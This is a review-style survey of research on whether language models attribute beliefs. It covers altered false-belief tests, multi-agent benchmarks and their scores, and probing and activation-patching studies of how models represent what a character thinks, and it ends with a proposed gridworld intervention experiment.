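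Newer models handle most of these alterations. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new items following Ullman's principles, because his originals may have been in the models' training data. They tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. All four passed the ordinary first-order Sally-Anne test. On 14 altered items, two of each of seven kinds, Claude averaged 71%, GPT-5 68%, and DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini 64% each. Claude scored 50% with its reasoning switched off. In one item, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, and corrected itself only when the researchers asked why.

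Most of the lost points came from items with two kinds of alteration. Three of the reasoning models scored zero on all four of these items, and GPT-5 got half credit on two. In one item, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu can see the flower there when he comes back, but Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that he would look on the chest.

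The models' wrong answers about Adu look like a learned story pattern. De Haan and colleagues argue instead that a model would have to picture the scene to notice the difference. One could test this by telling the models that Adu sees the flower as he walks in. If they then answered correctly, their difficulty would be working out what Adu can see. Michelson and colleagues found a similar weakness in Standoff, where the module for the opponent's view transferred worst.

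### What the statistics of language can explain

Trott and colleagues studied how much a learner can learn about beliefs from text alone. In February 2026 they reported on 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model read 192 versions of 12 stories. A character held a true belief in half the versions and a false one in the rest. A model that ignored what the character saw would score 50%.

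The models' average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models, 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one story. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, though Llama 3 70B Instruct, one of the largest models in a supplementary test, scored only 73.4%.

Fourteen of the 41 models gave reliably different log odds depending on whether the character saw the move. This is a weaker standard than answering correctly, because a model could give "fridge" the higher probability in both versions and still meet it if the margin were reliably smaller when David was away.

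Trott and colleagues tested whether language statistics could explain people's answers. They first predicted those answers from a model's log odds and a few features of the wording, then added whether the character had seen the move. This addition improved the prediction for every model, so what these models learned from text accounts for only part of people's sensitivity to what a character knows. The study left out the strongest closed models, so its scores are not an upper limit for language models.

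The 14 sensitive models were not just tracking reality, because the wine ends up in the fridge in both versions. But with only two places and no ignorance version, they could have done well by naming the place the wine had left whenever David was out. A design in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this shortcut easier to detect. The model gives a percentage to each of four containers. The character always believes that the object is in the blue one, while the model is told that it is now in the red one, in the purple one or just in "another container". If a model were tracking reality, its percentages would change with what it was told. If it were only predicting that the character would be wrong, it would not be expected to favour blue.

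### The effect of the word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 stories to 17 open-weight models. Larger models did better on the false-belief versions but worse on the true-belief ones. Much of this pattern depends on the word "thinks". Half of the stories end with a phrase like "David thinks the wine is in the", and the other half with one like "David goes to get the wine from the".

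The table gives their March 2026 results for four sizes of OLMo 2, tested before the models were trained to follow instructions. The last column is the sum of the two scores minus 100, which is how many percentage points more often a model chose the original place when the character had missed the move.

| Parameters | Verb | False belief correct | True belief correct | Effect of what the character saw |
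|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | thinks | 29% | 75% | 4 |
| 1 billion | goes | 25% | 77% | 2 |
| 7 billion | thinks | 56% | 69% | 25 |
| 7 billion | goes | 4% | 100% | 4 |
| 13 billion | thinks | 94% | 19% | 13 |
| 13 billion | goes | 54% | 90% | 44 |
| 32 billion | thinks | 98% | 35% | 33 |
| 32 billion | goes | 83% | 75% | 58 |

With the verb "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model got 94% of the false-belief stories right, but it also chose the original place in 81% of the true-belief stories, so what the character saw made little difference. A researcher who used only false-belief stories with this verb would badly overestimate the model. With "goes", the largest model changed its answer according to what the character saw more than any other model did, so its results are harder to dismiss.

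Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models have learned how people use the verb "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" often doubts that Bo did, and would otherwise say "knows". People show the same bias in these stories. Trott and colleagues found that the verb affected people about as much as it affected the average model, whereas what the character saw affected people more than it affected any model.

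A model can learn the plot of a false-belief story without memorising any particular one, so checks for copied stories settle only part of the contamination problem. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's public training data and did not find the test stories there. *MuSeToM* (2026) describes two checks on stories from two older tests, BigToM and OpenToM. The model has to produce an example from a named test in one check and continue a story from its first sentence in the other. No output matched the original in 100 trials for each combination of model, test and method, which makes word-for-word memory unlikely. Hu and colleagues add that if developers have trained a model on a type of test, writing new items of that type will not solve the problem.

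For the location items in the benchmark *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, January 2026), GPT-5.1 expanded a few expert examples into a large set of stories. Its answers matched those of two human annotators on 94.59% of the questions. The annotators agreed with each other on 96.25%, so the 364 questions that remained after revision should be clear to people. But a model that can write false-belief stories in bulk, with the right answers, has learned the pattern very well. GPT-5.1 was also one of the 22 models that Tong and colleagues tested, and it may have an advantage on a test it helped to write.

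### Ignorance and false belief in the same test

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, moved further from the standard plot. In half of their October 2026 study, the model reads a record of people walking around a simulated house, carrying objects and sending one another messages. It must then state where each person thinks each object is, or that the person doesn't know. For example, a person who searches a place and finds the object gone no longer knows where it is unless they have learned of another location.

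The researchers scored true beliefs, ignorance and false beliefs separately. The first three rows of the table show what an observer that made no mistakes would score under each strategy.

| Observer | True belief | Ignorance | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reality tracking* | *100%* | *0%* | *0%* |
| *Knowledge tracking* | *100%* | *100%* | *0%* |
| *Belief attribution* | *100%* | *100%* | *100%* |
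| Qwen3.5-4B | 54% | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59% | 73% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80% | 46% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 99% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-6.1 Sol rule out both reality tracking and knowledge tracking as explanations of their answers here. A learned Sally-Anne pattern is also unlikely to explain them, because a model couldn't use it to work out when to answer that somebody doesn't know, and a house has many wrong places to choose from. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on false belief than on ignorance, the opposite of what knowledge tracking predicts. Qwen3.5-9B comes closest to knowledge tracking, but it also got many true beliefs wrong, so it may simply have lost track of events.

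Even the best scores could have come from a model applying the rule that people believe an object is where they last saw it or heard it was. Yin and colleagues used a similar rule to compute the correct answers. The 247 false beliefs come from only 43 household set-ups, so they are not independent.

Some of the weaker models struggled mainly to work out who had learned what. When the researchers listed the locations each person had seen or heard about, Claude's score rose from 64% to 83% on false belief and from 48% to 85% on ignorance. Qwen3.5-27B improved about as much on ignorance, and its score on false belief doubled to 81%. The two smallest models still got at most a quarter of the false beliefs right.

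### Acting on an attributed belief

A model that can state a belief may still fail to use it. One way to test this is to have it play against an opponent. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) compared 251 people with four models in two games. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and a computer-controlled employer decides whether to inspect. The employer adapts to what the employee seems to expect, so the employee does better by anticipating the employer's choices.

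GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points per trial, which was not reliably different from what people earned. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, DeepSeek 18.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 14.2. Telling these three models to predict the employer's choice before making their own raised their earnings to 27.8, 25.1 and 22.4. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so the instruction must have helped those two in some other way. In the second game, a form of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than people.

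Unlike a false-belief test, these games don't separate belief attribution from behaviour prediction, because the opponent sees every past move and nothing changes out of its sight. A player can also do well by using rules about the opponent's past choices.

The household study by Yin and colleagues includes hidden changes and requires the model to act. In the second part, the model directs the people in the house towards a shared goal and can assign jobs, pass on information or send someone to explore. The researchers ran each task with and without telling the model what everyone currently believed.

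| Model (October 2026) | Beliefs stated correctly | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4% | 92.5% | 97.5% |

Claude stated far fewer beliefs correctly than GPT-6.1 Sol but completed as many tasks. Three simple scripts help to explain how. A script that relied on where things really were completed only 13 of 43 tasks, since a correct instruction may be of little use to someone who lacks the information behind it. A script that relied on people's beliefs completed 42, and one that explored first completed 39. A high completion rate therefore suggests that a model did more than track where things really were, but it doesn't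 show that the model used people's beliefs.

Qwen3.5-9B had the opposite problem. When the researchers supplied the beliefs and asked where a person would think an object was, it answered correctly 99% of the time. But in 35 of 40 tasks with the same help, it never assigned anyone a job.

Gemini's accuracy in stating beliefs was loosely linked to its accuracy in using them for individual decisions. At 218 points in the household records, the researchers asked Gemini to state everyone's beliefs and, in a separate request, to choose where a particular person would expect to find an object. When it stated everyone's beliefs correctly, it chose the right place 87% of the time (177 of 203). When it got some beliefs wrong, it still chose the right place in 11 of 15 cases, which suggests that many of its errors concerned beliefs that the decision didn't depend on.

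The scheduling half of the study shows how a model can score highly without distinguishing what people believe from what is true. Five people have to fit in five meetings at the lowest cost. Two of them learn that an appointment everyone thought could be moved is fixed. In the private version, each tells only one colleague, so others have outdated information about the calendar. The model has to work out the best plan from each person's point of view.

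On stories where the researchers could compare belief attribution with planning, Claude stated all 455 sets of beliefs correctly but found the best plan in only 309 cases (67.9%). When the researchers supplied the correct beliefs on a slightly smaller set, Claude's success rate rose from 69% to at most 84%, so much of the shortfall lies in the planning.

The plans are also a poor measure of whether a model uses the person's beliefs. In 466 of 485 cases (96.1%), the best plan for the real calendar was also the best plan given the person's beliefs, so a model that tracked only the real calendar would nearly always have been right, as in the three-box example. In the other 19 cases, which came from just six scheduling tasks, Gemini chose the plan that fit the person's beliefs every time, Qwen3.5-27B did so 13 times, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol 10 times each, and the two smallest models never.

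### When the model's own view is limited

In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026), several copies of a model each control an agent in a simulated 3D house, rather than reading a full account of events. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages. In one task, an agent opens a fridge but never tells the teammates who need to know. After each run, the researchers ask the agents what their teammates know, for example what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

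The table shows average success over three runs. For the models with an asterisk, some runs are missing and count as failures.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions correct | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
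| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise the hard tasks, where the models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average but none completed any task in all three runs. They conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably act on it.

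The standard tasks don't show this gap. On average, the seven models completed 18.7% of these tasks and answered 19.1% of the questions correctly, and both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions. The hard tasks probably show the gap partly because a program generated them mostly from examples that current models had failed. This lowers completion rates but doesn't necessarily make the questions harder, and every model answered more questions correctly on the hard tasks than on the standard ones.

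The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they all had full information, so they were able to perform the physical actions. They examined 40 failures and traced 37 to coordination problems. In one of these, the only agent that knew which table to use addressed its first message to a teammate it could not reach.

To avoid such mistakes, an agent has to track who knows what and tell teammates what they don't know. It rarely has to work out what a mistaken teammate believes, and the questions are also mainly about what teammates know. An agent that tracked only knowledge could therefore do well on both measures, so even a perfect score would not show that it attributes false beliefs.

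## Looking for beliefs inside a network

Even a perfect score on a false-belief test doesn't show whether an observer attributes beliefs or predicts actions directly from cues. The two kinds of observer would differ inside a network, because only one that attributes beliefs has a quantity that represents where Sally thinks the marble is. Researchers can look for that quantity because they can record and change every number a network computes.

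The evidence they find comes in three grades, from weakest to strongest:

- A probe, a small model trained on the network's internal activity, can read what the actor believes.
- The probe passes control tests, which check that it isn't succeeding for some other reason.
- Changing the quantity and nothing else changes the network's prediction as a different belief would.

A probe, a separate classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, can show that the information is present but not that the network uses it. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018), a probe read a gridworld agent's position, and its answers grew more certain as the agent saw more of the room, as a belief state should. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested whether a network uses such information in a box-pushing puzzle, by using probes to rewrite the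 network's activity and checking whether its moves changed to match. Most of the probes had little effect, and only the probe for box directions had a strong effect.

### Probes for what a character believes

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) found that simple probes could read a character's belief from a language model's activity, separately from what the model itself represents as true. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families.

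In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story and misses it in another. The model reads the story and then a statement about what the pitcher contains. One probe must predict from the model's activity whether the statement is true, and another must predict whether Noor would think it is true.

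The probe for the facts reached 95% accuracy even on the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. The probe for Noor's belief was less accurate, at about 80% for Llama-2 13B and 60% for Pythia 12B, where guessing would give about 50%. Its accuracy rose with model size and with fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning added up to 29 percentage points for Llama-2 7B and 26 for Pythia 6.9B, but very little for Llama-2 70B.

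The largest probes had over 16,000 adjustable numbers, enough to memorise quirks of the examples. To test for this, Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and those probes did no better than chance. Probes that received only a compressed version of the activity kept most of their accuracy. So the Llama-2 probes' accuracy reflected a real pattern, but accuracy on Pythia was too low for the comparison to be informative.

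Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out that the probe relies on another real cue, such as the sentence about whether Noor saw the swap. That sentence isn't enough by itself if the statements vary, because "almond milk" fits Noor's belief when she saw the swap and "oat milk" fits it when she didn't. For the probe to succeed, the network must have combined what she saw with the content of the statement. But a network that applied the rule "people believe what they last saw" would combine them too.

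The pattern was also fragile. Accuracy on Noor's belief generally fell when the researchers added ten random tokens (words or pieces of words) or an irrelevant statement from another story. It fell even when they specified that the belief statement referred to the end of the story, which should have made the task clearer. Telling the model what Noor believed at the start improved accuracy. Probes for the facts stayed at around 95% or above throughout, so these models represent what is true much more stably than what a character thinks.

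Bortoletto and colleagues then tried to strengthen the pattern by steering the models. For each layer they computed

v = average of [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)],

where a is the model's activity after reading story p with the right answer, c⁺, or the wrong one, c⁻. They added a multiple of v to the activity while the model processed its answer. The table shows how often Llama-2 models answered correctly on both the true-belief and the false-belief version of a story. The researchers computed v from the belief questions only.

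| Model | Belief questions | With steering | Action questions | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44% | 54% | 44% | 54% |
| 7B chat | 55% | 57% | 37% | 53% |
| 13B | 35% | 66% | 37% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 47% | 91% | 38% | 54% |
| 70B | 78% | 95% | 48% | 73% |
| 70B chat | 56% | 89% | 52% | 60% |

These are large gains, and they carry over to questions about what the character will do. But v is the same for every story, so it can't stand for "Noor thinks it is oat milk". It may make the models attend more to the character's view, or it may just push them towards right answers. Steering also improved scores on stories in which the event didn't change the object, which fits the second explanation. To show that a network uses a particular belief, researchers have to replace the content of that belief.

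### How Llama looks up what a character knows

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In its stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. It should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains, unless the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model answered 95% of the questions correctly when the story didn't say who could see whom, and 92% when it did.

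To find out how, the researchers ran the model on pairs of stories, using 80 pairs in each test. For each pair, they copied part of the model's activity at one layer from the second run into the first, then let the first run continue. If the copied part encodes what they think it does, they can predict how the answer will change.

Prakash and colleagues concluded that the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second. At the word "coffee", the model stores the IDs of Carla and the cup together with the drink's own ID. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model looks back for the drink word with matching IDs and retrieves "second drink". They call this step the binding lookback. The model then uses "second drink" to fetch the word "coffee", a step they call the answer lookback.

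One test reversed the order of the characters and containers in the second story and changed the drinks, so that the right answer for that story was the first drink, tea. When the researchers copied the activity at the final token in layers 34 to 52 from this story into the original, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activity seems to have represented "first drink", which is beer in the original story. Copying after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

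| Activity copied from the second run | Layers with the effect | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | 34–52 | "Coffee" to "beer" |
| Final token | After 56 | "Coffee" to "tea" |
| Both drink words, from a story with the two sentences in reverse order | 33–38 | "Coffee" to "beer" |
| Characters and containers, with the drink words held fixed | 20–34 | "Coffee" to "beer" |
| Sentences about who can see whom | 10–23 | "Unknown" to a drink |
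| Question and answer tokens, from a story where the character can see | After 31 | "Unknown" to a drink |
| Both of these at once | After 10 | "Unknown" to a drink |

In the test on the drink words, each word received activity from the same word in the other story. Only the stored order differed, so the drink's meaning can't explain the change.

The last three rows concern a separate step, the visibility lookback, which brings in what one character saw of another. Between layers 24 and 31, copying the activity of either the visibility sentences or the question and answer alone had no effect, but copying both together worked. Prakash and colleagues infer that the model matches the two in these layers and then retrieves information about the character who was seen. They think this information is the character's ordering ID, but they can't confirm this from stories with two characters.

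The same tests gave similar results on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. With three characters, all three models could still answer when nobody saw anyone else, but none answered reliably once the story included details of who could see whom.

Nobody in these stories holds a false belief, because no container changes after a character fills it. An observer that tracked only what each character knows would get every answer right. Prakash and colleagues also report preliminary tests on false beliefs, using stories like Noor's. When they copied activity from a true-belief story into a false-belief one, or the reverse, the model switched to the other possible answer, at roughly the same layers as before. However, the model stored the same kind of information in different parts of its activity for the two sets of stories, so it may not have a single belief variable for both.

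The lookup also isn't specific to beliefs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied sentences such as "Ann loves pie" in nine models and found that lookup by order works well only for short lists. In a list of 20 groups, each linking three items, it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour in the middle of the list. The models also used the paired word and a direct pointer to the answer. Llama therefore probably handles two characters with a simplified version of the process it uses for a long story.

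Internal tests can also explain a model's mistakes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on nested questions, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. When a model was right, hiding the paragraph that settled the question reduced the log-probability of its answer by 12 to 17 nats, which divides the probability by more than 160,000. Many wrong answers were right for a simpler question, such as where Amy thinks the cake is. In 81% of these cases for one model and 90% for the other, the paragraph that settled the simpler question mattered most, so the model had relied on evidence about the wrong point of view.

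### A shared store for belief and reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and asked for either Anna's view or the true colour. They found that the models separate Anna's belief from the facts by routing over a shared value slot, rather than by storing the two in different places.

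They first looked for a small part of the activity that controls the colour in the answer, which they call the value slot. When they copied this part from another text, the model answered with that text's colour. A slot found using only belief questions also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its full effect in three models. The slot holds a colour, but it doesn't determine whether that colour is what Anna believes or the true one.

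That choice happens at the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. They took activity from a text about someone's belief about a different object, involving a third colour, and copied a small part of it into a question that the model would normally answer with the true colour. The model instead answered with the colour Anna believed the object to be. Copying from a text about reality had the opposite effect. The switch worked every time, and the third colour never appeared in the answer, so the copied part selected a point of view without supplying a colour.

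The belief router and the reality router are largely separate, since using the wrong one had at most 28% of the effect of using the right one. The models also rely on these routers in ordinary use. In OLMo-2 7B, removing the belief router cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

The study also shows how a probe can mislead. In one model, a probe at the colour word classified perfectly whether the word came from a belief sentence or a reality sentence, but the slot that controls the answer there doesn't distinguish between the two. A researcher with only the probe result might conclude that the model keeps beliefs and facts apart at this point.

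Some texts stated the belief, while others left the model to infer it, for instance by saying that Carol saw Anna paint the cup blue but didn't see Ben paint it red. In models without fine-tuning, a slot found with one kind of text also controlled answers to the other kind, with 74% to 97% of its full effect. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. The Carol example is closer to a false-belief test than Prakash and colleagues' main stories, because Carol misses a change and the right answer is the old colour.

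The account is based on tests that used a few sentence templates and a few colours, in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers ran some checks on only one model. The results are good evidence about how these models handle simple sentences, but weaker evidence about how a model follows a long story.

### Whether such a mechanism attributes beliefs

On the favourable reading, these models do much of what the standard view of mindreading requires. The slot supplies the content of a belief, such as "blue", and the router marks it as what Anna thinks rather than what is true. The content can come from a statement or from what a character saw, and changing it changes the answer as a different belief would. If the models linked cues directly to answers, there would be no such intermediate step to change.

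On the sceptical reading, the models have a general way of storing and looking up information, and a rule for using it. They look up "Ann loves pie" in much the same way as a character's beliefs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by Steele and colleagues, extends the slot and router to fiction, other times and situations that might have happened but didn't. Prakash and colleagues even gave the model the rule in its instructions, which said that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that the model should otherwise answer "unknown". To follow this rule, a model has to keep track of who did what and who saw it, but it doesn't need any further concept of belief.

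The filing system's general use is only weak evidence against belief attribution. People may also use ordinary memory to keep track of what others think, and that wouldn't mean they don't attribute beliefs. There is also some evidence of more specialised parts. *Mechanist* (2026) describes "belief heads" in Pythia models, components that matter especially for questions about beliefs. During training, the effect of disabling these heads changed along with the models' ability to answer such questions.

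A stronger objection is that the models in these experiments only answer questions about beliefs. Steele and colleagues say they didn't test whether a model predicts actions from beliefs, and they take no position on whether what they found counts as belief. A record of person, object and place, which Butterfill and Apperly call a registration, would explain most of the results. To show that a model has more than registrations, researchers could change what it represents Anna as believing and check several predictions at once, including where she will look, what she will say and what will surprise her. The change in her predicted actions should also depend on what she wants.

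*Weight Patching* (2026) notes that the results of copying activity depend on how researchers construct the second input, which output they measure and how they interpret it. An effect at one place in a network doesn't show that the ability is located there, since that place may only pass on what other parts have computed.

### Running the test on a gridworld observer

A gridworld makes it easier to connect a represented belief to a predicted action, and ToMnet is a natural candidate for an intervention. The intervention would need to target the mental embedding, which summarises the current episode and feeds into the action prediction. Changing ToMnet's belief output would not change the predicted actions, because they don't depend on that output.

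The experiment could use this maze, in which # is a wall and a dot is a free cell:

```
L # A # R
. # . # .
. # . # .
. # . # .
. . G . .
# # . # #
# # . # #
# # D # #
```

The actor starts at A and walks straight down to the subgoal at G. It sees two cells in every direction, and walls don't block its view. From A it can therefore see both L and R, but from G it can see neither of them, nor D. The test would go as follows:

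1. Record an original episode with the actor's preferred object at L, and a donor episode with the object at R. In both, the object moves to D as the actor reaches G. The final maze and the actor's path are then identical, and only what the actor saw is different.
2. Check that the observer predicts "left" for the original and "right" for the donor. Reality tracking would predict "down" for both, and an observer that used only nearby cells would make the same prediction twice.
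3. Use many other pairs of episodes to find the part of the mental embedding that varies with where the actor saw the object.
4. Copy only that part from the donor into the original, and let the observer make its prediction.

With m for the mental embedding, the copying step is the one that Prakash and colleagues used:

m_new = P m_donor + (I − P) m_original

P keeps only the part found in step 3, and I − P keeps everything else. The current maze and the observer's summary of the actor's character stay as they were. If the observer uses the believed location, its prediction should change from "left" to "right", although nothing in the maze or the actor's path has changed. The size of the effect is

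(p_new − p_original) / (p_donor − p_original),

where p is the probability that the observer gives to "right". If p is 0.05 in the original, 0.85 in the donor and 0.77 after copying, the change has 90% of the largest effect one could expect. Copying a random part of the same size should have almost no effect.

ToMnet sees the whole maze, so it might store where the object used to be regardless of whether the actor saw it there. A different donor episode would detect this. The object starts at D, moves to R only when the actor is one step from G and can no longer see R, and returns to D as the actor reaches G. The actor never sees the object. If the observer represents what the actor believes, copying from this episode should leave it with no preference between left and right. If it represents only the object's earlier position, it should predict "right".

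The actor's preferences provide a further check. Suppose the object at L is blue, and the researchers swap in the character embedding of an actor that wants a pink object, whose location stays the same. Changing the believed location of the blue object should now have little effect on the predicted move. An observer that had merely linked "object seen on the right" to "goes right" would still change its prediction.
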